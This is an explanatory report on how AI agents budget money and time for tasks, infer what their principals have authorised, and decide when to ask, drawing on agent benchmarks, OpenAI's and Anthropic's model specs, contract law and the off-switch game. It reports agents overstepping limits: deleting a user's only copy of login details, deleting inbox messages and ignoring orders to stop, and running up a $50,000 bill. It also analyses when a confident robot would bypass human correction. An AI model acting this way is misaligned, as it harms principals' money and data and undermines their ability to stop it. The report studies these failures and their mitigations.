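A detour may involve several purchases, and an agent that spends too much on the first may not be able to afford the rest. Researchers have developed several ways to plan spending under a fixed limit.

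The simplest approach is to keep telling the agent how much of its budget is left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a study led from Google, Liu, Wang and colleagues added a note after each tool result showing how many searches and page visits the agent had used and how many remained. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions. With the note and a limit of ten searches and ten page visits, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, at a cost of 6.8 cents per question. Without the note, it needed a limit of 100 of each to reach 12.6%, at a cost of 9.9 cents per question.

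The note mainly helped the agent use more of its allowance and did not make it spend less at a given limit. With a limit of ten of each, the note raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8% but also raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents.

The full method, BATS, adds a plan that the agent revises as its budget shrinks. The agent also checks each proposed answer, then decides whether to accept it, continue on the same line or try another. With limits of 100, BATS answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent. It scored 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check, so about half of the gain came from continuing to work after that point.

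### INTENT

INTENT tries to predict whether an agent can afford the rest of its plan before it makes the next purchase. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 765 tasks that require outside tools, such as paid financial databases. Each task had a budget of 50 credits, and each tool use cost 5 to 50. An agent that went over budget failed the task, however good its answer was.

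When the agent proposes to use a tool, INTENT works through these steps:

1. A small language model invents a plausible successful result for the call, and the agent continues from there. This repeats until the agent reaches a final answer, which reveals the calls it intends to make.
2. A second small model estimates each call's probability of giving the agent what it wants.
3. INTENT divides the price of each call by that probability. This gives the expected cost if the agent keeps trying until the call succeeds.
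4. It adds up these costs and multiplies the total by a caution factor, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. If the result is above the remaining budget, it blocks the call and shows the agent the predicted calls, costs and probabilities so that it can make a new plan.

In one task the agent had to collect four kinds of financial data about Google. An agent that knew the prices and its remaining budget first bought cash flow data for 38 credits. It then bought a balance sheet for 23, even though it had noted that it had only 12 credits left. With INTENT, the agent again proposed the 38-credit purchase, but INTENT blocked it because the predicted chance of success was only 35%, which made the expected cost about 109 credits. The agent then tried a similar tool for 7 credits, but its predicted chance of success was 2%, for an expected cost of 350. It then found one for 9 credits, which left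 enough for the income statement and balance sheet.

The table compares INTENT with agents that received no prices and with agents that received prices and a running total.

| Model and method | Stayed within budget | Solved within budget | Average spending (credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no prices | 34.5% | 19.1% | 102.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prices and running total | 67.2% | 30.9% | 43.4 |
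| GPT-4.1 mini, INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 nano, no prices | 24.7% | 18.1% | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 nano, prices and running total | 87.6% | 48.5% | 38.1 |
| GPT-5 nano, INTENT | 100% | 76.0% | 29.2 |

Even with full information, GPT-4.1 mini went over budget on about a third of the tasks and GPT-5 nano on about an eighth. Both are small models that newer ones have overtaken, so current agents may do better. INTENT never went over budget because it has a hard cap. Other methods with the same cap also stayed within budget, but they solved fewer tasks. With GPT-4.1 mini, the best existing method, a version of BATS, solved 53.0% of tasks.

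A much simpler version of INTENT gave most of the benefit. It skipped the simulation and checked only the next call, dividing its price by its chance of success. With GPT-4.1 mini, it solved 60.2% of the tasks, compared with 63.8% for the full method. The full method also used about three times as many tokens as simply giving the agent the prices. The 50-credit budget didn't count those tokens, so a principal who pays for tokens as well as calls would save less than the table suggests.

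Dividing the cost by the chance of success assumes that each attempt is as likely to work as the last. That is reasonable for a search engine that sometimes returns poor results, but not for the accounting agent's repeated repair attempts. If the agent could keep rebuilding the $250 extraction tool with a 70% chance of success each time, a working tool would cost $357 on average and the break-even point would still be 179 contracts. But there would be a 9% chance that the first two attempts failed, and a third would bring the total to $750 or more.

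### Budget-Aware Value Tree Search

An agent may also have to choose which of several open lines of work to pursue. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a search method that explores widely while the budget is large and concentrates on the best option as the budget shrinks.

The method arranges the agent's partial attempts as branches of a tree. After each step, the same model judges how much progress the step made and adds this to the branch's score. Scoring the change is meant to counter the model's tendency to be overconfident about how well an attempt is going overall. If a step made no progress, the agent tries a different approach. The method then picks the next branch at random, giving each a weight of

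weight = V^(1/r),

where V is the branch's score and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. The budget limits both tool calls and tokens, and r is whichever fraction is smaller.

Suppose one branch scores twice as high as another. With the full budget remaining, the method picks the higher-scoring branch two-thirds of the time. With half the budget left, it does so 80% of the time, and with a fifth left, 97% of the time. If the budget is nearly gone and the agent has no answer yet, the method makes it answer from the most promising branch.

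Li and colleagues tested the tree search on four sets of questions that require combining several facts. They compared it with running independent attempts until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the tree search answered 33.8% of questions correctly using five tool calls, while the independent attempts reached 33.4% using 20.

At a limit of ten calls, independent attempts scored 26.8%, and a tree that chose branches at random scored 21.5%. Adding the progress scores raised the tree's score to 30.9%. Adjusting the choice of branch as the budget ran down raised it to 38.8%, which was much of the total improvement.

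An agent building the extraction tool could use the same idea. It might try several designs while it has most of its $250, then work almost entirely on the best one when it has $50 left. Li and colleagues also prove that a large enough budget makes the search very likely to reach an answer, but they assume that there is a path on which every step makes progress, and no such path exists if the tool can't be built.

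### Where the budget comes from

All three planning methods are designed to get the best result within a limit that the researchers chose (100 searches, 50 credits or five tool calls). The methods provide no way to tell whether the principal would have granted that limit.

This matters most for methods that generally keep working until the budget is gone, such as BATS and the tree search. Spending the whole budget is sensible when the principal has set it aside for the task. When the budget is implicit, the principal would usually prefer to spend less. If an agent guessed that its principal would tolerate spending $250 and spent it all on a slightly better tool, it could waste money while staying within the budget.

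The break-even rule has a similar gap, because the principal might refuse a detour that pays for itself on average. With a 50% chance of 400 more contracts, the $250 tool gains the principal $58 on average. But there is only a 35% chance that the contracts arrive and the tool works, in which case the principal gains $590. The other 65% of the time, the principal loses $210 or $250. A large company might readily accept that gamble, but someone who expected to pay $40 to have 20 contracts read probably would not.

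## Inferring how much time and money the principal has authorised

Preparation that is worthwhile on average can still take more time or money than the principal was prepared to risk. If the principal hasn't stated a budget, the agent has to infer one from what it knows about them and the task. It can't know the exact limit, so it should estimate how likely the principal is to accept spending a given amount of either.

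### Evidence from the task

The best starting point is usually the price of doing the task in the ordinary way. Someone who asks an agent to read 20 contracts at $2 each has in effect agreed to spend about $40, as long as they know roughly what reading costs. The agent should compare that figure with the most the principal could end up paying. The cheap extraction tool costs $40, but if it fails the agent still has to read the contracts, which brings the total to $80. Many principals would forgive that overrun. With the expensive tool the total could reach $290, over seven times the ordinary price, which few principals would forgive.

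Larger tasks leave more room for preparation. Reading 2,000 contracts directly would cost $4,000, and a $250 tool would add only about 6% to that if it failed. The value of the result matters too. A principal who could lose a $10,000 discount by missing a renewal date might gladly pay $290 for a more reliable reading, but the agent can consider this only if it has some evidence of what is at stake.

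A deadline limits how long the agent can prepare. If the contracts are due on Friday, a tool that will be ready on Saturday is no use for them at any price. But the principal may not want the agent to work until Friday, since they may need time to check the results, so the deadline isn't a time budget. The agent can also infer little from a deadline about how much it may spend. In the DN42 case, the deadline was just the date an access key expired.

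Past approvals are more direct evidence, provided the earlier task was similar. Suppose the principal once approved $100 of preparation for a job that would otherwise have cost $1,000. The agent then has some reason to think they accept spending a tenth of a job's cost on preparation. For the 20 contracts, that would be $4. The agent has much less reason to treat the $100 as a standing allowance. Silence about an earlier expense is weak evidence, because the principal may not have noticed the expense.

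### Why access is not permission

The tools a principal gives an agent indicate what sort of work they expect. An agent with a document reader and a code editor can reasonably assume that it may write a short program. If its plan requires opening a new account, the plan probably goes beyond what the principal had in mind.

Access to a credit card or cloud account is weaker evidence of how much the agent may spend than it seems. The bank set the card's limit without knowing about the task, and the cloud account may have no limit. People also give agents broad access because narrow access takes longer to set up.

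The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier the principal would be to give this access if they accepted the expense than if they didn't. Suppose the agent initially sees a 20% chance that its principal would accept the $250 tool, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then finds that it can use the principal's cloud account. If 90% of principals who would accept the expense connect such an account, and so do 60% of those who wouldn't, the odds go up by a factor of 1.5:

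0.25 × (0.9 / 0.6) = 0.375, or a probability of 27%.

The agent has learned very little. Suppose instead that the principal has given it a prepaid card loaded with $250 for this task. If 50% of willing principals would do that but only 2% of unwilling ones, the probability that the principal is willing rises from 20% to 86%.

The law on people who act for others makes a similar distinction. Under section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of US common law, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal has expressly or impliedly asked for, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The test is what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal. Renting a $5 server might well be incidental to scanning a network, but renting five large ones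 would be hard to justify that way.

Under apparent authority (section 2.03), a company can have to pay for a purchase it never permitted if its conduct led the seller reasonably to believe that the employee could make it. A company card can therefore be enough to commit the company's money even when the employee wasn't authorised to make the purchase. The employee may then have to compensate the company for the loss.

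### OpenAI's agreed scope

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, requires a model to act within a scope of autonomy that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must stop to ask. The product's design can set the scope, or the model can negotiate it with the user, as a consulting firm would with a client.

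OpenAI proposes recording the scope in a form that the platform can check and enforce. Its example has five fields, and the right-hand column below shows how an agent might fill them in for the 20 contracts.

| Field in OpenAI's example | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Document reader and code editor |
| latest_time | Friday at 5 p.m. |
| max_cost | $80, including the agent's own computation |
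| tool_constraints | No new accounts or subscriptions |
| additional_details | May spend up to $40 on an extraction tool |

The $80 would let the agent try the cheap tool and still read the contracts directly if it failed.

Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the model stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI also prohibits some high-risk activities unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises them. Its examples include acquiring resources and starting sub-agents, which are other AI agents that do part of the work. A detour that involves renting servers or using sub-agents therefore seems to need explicit permission. OpenAI doesn't define resource acquisition, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a $5 server. Writing a program isn't among the examples, but it still uses part of the budget. OpenAI notes that even generating text can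 use the user's time and money.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how a model can supply a missing budget. A user asks for a business trip from San Francisco to London and tells the model to book everything through their saved travel account. The model has access to the money and a clear instruction to spend it, but no budget. In the reply OpenAI recommends, the model proposes spending $4,000 in total and completing the reservations within 24 hours, and asks the user to confirm before it books anything.

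Once the model and the user have agreed on a scope, the model must keep to it, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. A model with a limit of $80 would have to ask before building a $250 extraction tool, even if it expected the tool to pay for itself.

OpenAI also warns against making the scope too narrow, because a user who has to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything. If the user's wishes remain unclear, the model may make reasonable assumptions, as long as the result would be acceptable in any plausible scenario and involves no significant unapproved risk. For an implicit budget, this means spending only what nearly any principal in that position would accept.

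OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a replacement for this version on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can now explicitly override the principle that models should control their side effects, which was previously a fixed rule. This may make little difference, since users could already agree to a wide scope. Under the new version, models also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating, so a model that isn't allowed to buy something shouldn't have a sub-agent buy it.

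OpenAI's Model Spec also has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's summary is that the model should adapt to the user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the current request. An agent could therefore use past approvals to estimate a budget, but a new instruction to keep costs down would take priority.

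Actual models may behave differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims the Spec up to three months ahead of its current models, and that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They ask Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the user's deeper goals and unstated preferences. For example, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an agent that sees how a tool could help with future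 contracts should suggest the tool before spending $250 on it.

Askell and colleagues also warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. Waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, so they want Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse, and to keep doing useful work in the meantime. They think pausing is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

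In the contract example, the agent could ask about the tool and start reading contracts directly while it waits. If the principal then approves the tool, the agent has missed an average saving of $1.40 on each contract it has already read. If the principal refuses, the agent has lost nothing, because it would have had to read those contracts anyway.

A recorded limit gives the principal a number they can check and software can enforce. But somebody has to set it, and a limit written for one task may not suit the next. An agent using its own judgement can handle situations nobody planned for, though the principal can't easily predict how much it will spend. Askell and colleagues accept that rules make most sense when mistakes are serious enough for predictability to be critical. Spending a large amount of someone else's money seems to meet that test, so it would be sensible to set a firm limit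 for large sums and let the agent use its judgement below that limit.

### Thresholds in contracts and car repairs

People who do paid work for others have more precise rules about when to ask. Clause 52.232-20 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation applies to contracts in which the government reimburses a contractor's costs. In the clause's long-standing form, the contractor must notify the government in writing when it expects its costs over the next 60 days to bring the total above 75% of the estimate, or when it expects the final cost to be higher, or substantially lower, than previously estimated. The government doesn't have to pay costs above the estimate unless it agrees in writing to raise the estimate, and the contractor doesn't have to keep working at its own expense.

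The 60 days give the government time to respond before the money runs out. For an AI agent, the equivalent period would be the time the principal usually takes to reply. Suppose the principal has authorised $250, the agent is spending $10 an hour, and replies take eight hours. The 75% threshold is $187.50, and the agent will spend $80 while it waits, so it should ask once it has spent $107.50. It can keep working and will have $62.50 left when the reply arrives.

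California has a stricter rule for car repairs. Under section 9884.9 of its Business and Professions Code, a garage must give the customer a written estimate and get permission before starting work. If the garage later finds that the estimate is too low, it must then get the customer's consent before doing the extra work, however small the excess, and can't rely on general permission given at the start.

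Sometimes the garage has to dismantle part of the car to find out what the repair will cost. The state's regulations then require a separate estimate for the dismantling, including the cost of reassembly. An AI agent is in a similar position if it wants to spend $30 on a trial version of a tool to learn what the full version would cost. It can ask for the $30 first, and the principal can decide about the rest once there is a better estimate.

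These comparisons have limits. The contractor and the garage start from a written estimate, whereas an agent with an implicit budget has to propose a figure before it can apply any percentage. The contractor and the garage also have a financial reason to ask, because they may not get paid for unauthorised work. An AI agent has no money to lose, so its principal usually bears the whole cost. The *Restatement* also treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense.

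AI agents can also spend money much faster than human contractors. The accounting agent ran up its $50,000 bill in less than an hour, so its principal might not have seen a message in time to stop it. An agent that can spend this quickly should stop while it waits for an answer, even if a human contractor in its position could reasonably continue.

### How well agents recognise unstated limits

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested whether agents stay within what a user has asked for when the task is harmless. Using a system called OverEager-Gen, they created 500 scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times in total, on four coding products and six underlying models.

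In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obviously rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the login details for a live system. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, whereas a cautious agent would have deleted the two rubbish files and asked about the rest.

Qu and colleagues counted a run as overeager if the agent did something unauthorised that changed its environment or exposed sensitive information. To find out how much agents depend on explicit limits, they wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one included a block of text setting out what the user had consented to. The table shows how often Claude Code was overeager with each of three models.

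| Model | Limits stated | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect was much weaker in the main set of 500 scenarios, where the wording of the request, the number of files and other features also varied. With GLM-4.6, the gap between scenarios with explicit limits and those with none was only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The larger effect came from 76 scenarios that Qu and colleagues picked by hand, and they regard it as an upper bound. Stating the limits probably helps somewhat, but a principal can't rely on it to stop the agent from overstepping.

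The choice of product made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. The extra caution didn't visibly reduce task completion, which was about 75% in OpenHands and 70% to 74% in the other three products, although Qu and colleagues left out the OpenHands runs that timed out. They also tested the products without the permission checks that might have stopped some overeager actions in normal use.

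The rates may be somewhat too high. The researchers used an automatic checker with fixed rules, and in a sample of 50 runs, human reviewers agreed with 19 of the 25 it flagged. None of the 24 categories of overstepping concerned spending, and an agent that is careless with files may be careful with money, or the other way round.

### Rules that people write for themselves

If stating limits helps, principals could write standing rules that apply to every task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without a professional software background, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had given it, and seven went further, such as buying $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass.

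One group had to approve or reject every action. In a second group, a Claude model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Method | Unrequested actions blocked | Questions per person | Total time per person |
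|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Screening by a model | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference from the group that approved every action was statistically significant, but the difference from the model-screened group was not after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also saved little time, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. The assistant therefore referred most decisions back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about.

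In this small test, the screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with three of the eleven necessary ones. Unrequested actions still went ahead because participants approved 46% of them.

This also shows why a single approval is weak evidence of an implicit budget. Among people who reviewed every action, 35% approved the same $12 insurance, compared with 50% of those with a screening model and 61% of those whose own rules sent the question back to them. The last figure leaves out people who had chosen "allow" or "never" for spending, so the groups aren't perfectly comparable. Still, participants approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions they had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take.

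An approval does authorise that purchase, and some participants may have liked the idea of insurance. They also had no money at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. People might have refused more often if they had been spending their own money.

Part of the trouble was that the rules were so broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the participant had asked for, while an "allow" rule would have permitted the insurance and the lounge pass. Yan suggests more specific rules based on the amount, recipient or purpose, and a system that proposes a narrower rule after repeated approvals. For detours, a principal might allow preparation that costs no more than half the ordinary price of the task, up to $50, and require the agent to ask before spending more. This would have let the agent spend $20 on preparation for the 20 contracts. The study didn't test rules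 of this kind.

### Hard caps

Instructions and agreed limits work only if the agent follows them. Yan cites the case of an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A hard cap doesn't depend on the agent, because a payment provider or other outside system refuses transactions above it.

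Screening by another AI model doesn't offer the same protection. Yan also built a system in which a Claude model sorted tools into categories based on their descriptions, so that the user's rules could apply to them. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. The system also judged what a tool could do in general, so it couldn't distinguish a $5 purchase from a $5,000 one.

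A spending limit works as a cap only if it takes effect before the money is spent. An alert based on AWS's billing data comes too late because the data is delayed. A prepaid balance can work well unless it refills automatically, in which case the real limit is whatever can be charged to the linked card or bank account.

A cap should also cover every agent working on the task. OpenAI requires sub-agents to operate under the same scope as the agent that delegates to them. If the software gave each of four sub-agents its own $250 allowance, they could spend $1,000 in total without any of them exceeding its limit, so they need to draw on a single balance. When spending reaches the cap, the software has to shut down any servers the agent has already rented as well as block new purchases.

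The agent should normally have to ask well before it reaches the cap. If it is allowed to spend up to $250 without asking and the payment system also cuts it off at $250, the principal may first hear of a problem when the work stops half finished. With the 75% threshold in the earlier example, the agent would ask at $107.50, and the cap would matter only if it failed to ask or kept spending after a refusal.

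The cap on an agent's spending should not also be its budget. A principal might put a $500 limit on a card to contain fraud without wanting an agent to spend nearly that much on preparation. Showing the agent the higher figure could encourage it to spend more, as happened when Liu, Wang and colleagues told a research agent how much of its allowance remained. The principal would be safer telling the agent what they are happy to spend and letting the payment system enforce the higher limit.

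## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

An agent must ask first when its plan would exceed an agreed limit. Below the limit it may go ahead, but a question can still save the principal money if the answer would change what the agent does. The agent can use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, to estimate how much the answer is worth and compare that with the burden of interrupting the principal.

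### The value of an answer

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after hearing the answer instead of deciding now. Suppose a detour is worth U to the principal relative to the direct route. U is positive if the detour saves money overall and negative if it loses money. The agent doesn't know U, but the answer to a yes-or-no question would reveal it. The answer is then worth

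E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probability, and max picks the larger of two numbers. The zero is the value of the direct route, since U measures value relative to that route.

E[max(U, 0)] is the average result if the agent asks. Once it knows U, it takes the detour if U is positive and the direct route if not, so it gets the larger of U and 0. It has to average over both cases because it doesn't know the answer before it asks.

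max(E[U], 0) is the result if the agent decides now. It has only the average value of the detour to go on, so it takes the detour if that average is positive and the direct route otherwise. The agent should ask if the difference between the two terms is larger than the interruption cost.

An answer is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer was, as Gross explains in *Value of Information*, a lecture for engineering students. Its value is never negative, because the agent can ignore it. A fallible answer is never worth more than one that is always right, so the formula gives an upper limit on an answer's value.

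### Asking about the 400 contracts

In the contract example, the agent can ask whether 400 more contracts are on the way. The values of U below already allow for the 30% chance that the tool fails, because the principal can't tell the agent whether it will work.

| | $40 tool | $250 tool |
|---|---|---|
| U if more contracts are coming | +$548 | +$338 |
| U if they aren't | −$12 | −$222 |
| Average result of asking first | $274 | $169 |
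| Average result of deciding now | $268 | $58 |
| Value of the answer | $6 | $111 |

Suppose the question takes ten minutes of the principal's time, which is worth $60 an hour, so asking costs $10. The agent should ask before building the $250 tool, because the principal gains $101 on average. It should build the $40 tool without asking, because the question would cost $4 more than it was worth.

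The average benefit of a tool is a poor guide to whether the agent should ask before building it. The $40 tool gains the principal $268 on average and the $250 tool only $58, but asking is worth far more before building the $250 tool because the principal loses more if it turns out not to be needed. An agent that doesn't ask will build either tool, since both pay off on average. Half the time no more contracts arrive, and the principal loses $12 on the $40 tool or $222 on the $250 tool. Asking prevents that loss, so it is worth an average of $6 for the $40 tool and $111 for the $250 tool.

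If the detour looks like a bad bet, the agent's default is the direct route, and the possible mistake is a missed gain instead of a loss. Both cases fit one formula. If the detour gains G with probability p and otherwise loses L, the answer is worth

min(p × G, (1 − p) × L).

The table shows how the value changes with the chance that more contracts are coming.

| Chance of more contracts | Value before the $40 tool | Value before the $250 tool |
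|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.48 | $3.38 |
| 5% | $11.40 | $16.90 |
| 25% | $9.00 | $84.50 |
| 40% | $7.20 | $133.20 |
| 50% | $6.00 | $111.00 |
| 75% | $3.00 | $55.50 |
| 95% | $0.60 | $11.10 |
| 99% | $0.12 | $2.22 |

The answer is worth most when building and not building are equally good on average, at the break-even chances of about 2% and 40%. The agent doesn't need a precise probability to use these figures. Before building the $250 tool, a $10 question is worth asking at any chance between 3% and 95%. Before building the $40 tool, the answer is always worth less than $12, so a wrong decision about whether to ask can't cost much.

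The principal may also be wrong about the contracts. If their answer is wrong 5% of the time, its value before building the $250 tool falls from $111 to $97. Before building the $40 tool, its value falls from $6 to zero, because the agent would build that tool whatever the principal said. Even after a "no", there would be a 5% chance of more contracts, and the $40 tool is worth building if the chance is above 2%.

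In these figures, a loss of $250 counts as exactly 25 times as bad as a loss of $10. For many people it is worse than that, so an agent working for one of them should ask somewhat more often than the formula implies.

### Howard's bidding problem

The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the theory in *Information Value Theory* (1966), using the example of a company that must bid for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything up to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything up to $2 million. The company's best bid is then $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000.

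Learning its own cost in advance would raise the company's expected profit by only about $10,000, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by $281,000. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company could then work out whether it can win and how much it can charge. Similarly, what an agent is least sure about may not be what it should ask about. It may have no idea which font the contracts use, but the answer wouldn't change its plan.

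### Horvitz's rules for acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then either opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked the user whether they wanted one, or did nothing.

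Horvitz assigned values to acting, asking and doing nothing, depending on whether the user wants the service. Acting is the best option if they want it and the worst if they don't. Asking usually falls in between, because it delays a service the user wants but is less annoying than an unwanted appointment. The expected value of each option therefore changes steadily with the probability that the user wants the service. The software should do nothing if that probability is below a lower threshold, act if it is above an upper one, and ask if it is between the two.

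In the contract example, if a question costs c, the agent should take the direct route without asking when the chance of more contracts is below c / G, and build the tool without asking when that chance is above 1 − c / L.

| Tool | Cost of a question | Direct route if the chance is below | Build without asking if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $10 | 1.8% | 16.7% |
| $250 | $10 | 3.0% | 95.5% |
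| $250 | $50 | 14.8% | 77.5% |

If a question costs $50, the agent should never ask before building a $40 tool, because the question costs more than the answer could save. It should build the tool without asking if the chance that the tool pays off is above the break-even point of 2%.

Horvitz says the thresholds should change with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. When the user is in a hurry, failing to provide a service they want does more harm, so the threshold should be lower. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Setting the thresholds is probably easier than assigning a number to how annoying an unwanted action is.

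LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing an hour. Similarly, an agent that is unsure about the $250 tool can start reading the 20 contracts.

### The off-switch game

LookOut asked users what they wanted to do. An agent can instead announce a plan and give the principal a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has a reason to do this. In the game, a robot can act immediately, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human and switching off is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know U.

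The robot's incentive to wait is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. A perfectly rational human allows every action that helps and stops every action that harms. The first term then becomes E[max(U, 0)], which gives the same formula as for the value of information. For the $250 tool, letting a perfectly informed and rational principal decide would be worth $111.

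With such a human, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot's uncertainty about what the human wants is enough to make it accept being switched off, without a separate rule, because the human's decision carries information that the robot lacks.

That reason disappears when the robot is certain. A rational human would only confirm what the robot already believes, so waiting gains nothing. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will see every correction as a mistake and estimate that it does better by acting without waiting. *Claude's Constitution* and similar documents can still direct an agent to defer in such cases, even though the calculation gives it no reason to.

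The reason also weakens when the human judges badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They show what is at stake for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions depend on U. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. Waiting makes sense if the robot is uncertain enough and the human discerning enough for the gain to exceed the loss.

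Even a small error rate can make asking for approval a net loss. In the contract example, if the principal makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting for approval of the $250 tool is still worth $97. Waiting for approval of the $40 tool is worth −$8, because the principal will occasionally block a tool that would have saved $548. A mistaken answer to a factual question did no such harm because the agent could ignore it, but the agent can't ignore a refusal once it has asked for approval.

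Asking a principal who approves everything is worth nothing, because the agent does what it would have done anyway. Participants in Yan's experiment approved many actions they hadn't asked for, so the value of a real approval may be well below the ideal figure.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studied a version of the off-switch problem in which the robot learns about the human's preferences from a signal. It found that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will keep deferring only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

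Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty about what its principal wanted matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Waiting also has no downside in their game, whereas an agent with a real principal has to subtract the burden of the interruption from the value of asking. Exaggerated uncertainty would therefore lead it to ask too often.

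### A procedure for language models

LookOut had one service to offer and one probability to estimate. An agent based on a language model may face many possible wishes and many possible questions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had the model itself estimate the quantities in the calculation. At each turn, their agent works through these steps:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
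2. The agent calculates the expected value of its best action under those probabilities.
3. The model proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how the user would reply under each possibility, which gives the probability of each answer.
5. The model revises its probabilities as if it had heard each answer, and the agent finds the best action in each case.
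6. The agent averages the results, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of a question. It asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts if none is above zero.

The agent then repeats the process with the user's real answer. The procedure needs no extra training, and the only number to set for questions is the penalty for asking each one.

Dong and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains:

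- Guessing which of 100 animals the user has in mind, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess.
- Diagnosing which of 15 diseases a patient has, based on real conversations with doctors, with a reward of 10.
- Choosing which of three flights a user would prefer, after seeing five of their earlier choices.
- Buying a product online from a description that leaves out details such as size and colour.

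They compared it mainly with confidence thresholds, where the agent keeps asking until its stated confidence reaches a level such as 90%. Other agents asked a fixed number of questions, asked none, or decided for themselves. The table shows the scores for GPT-4.1 after subtracting the penalty for asking questions. The scores in the games row work out to the sum of ten animal games and one diagnosis.

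| Task | Cost of a question | Value of information | Best confidence threshold | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
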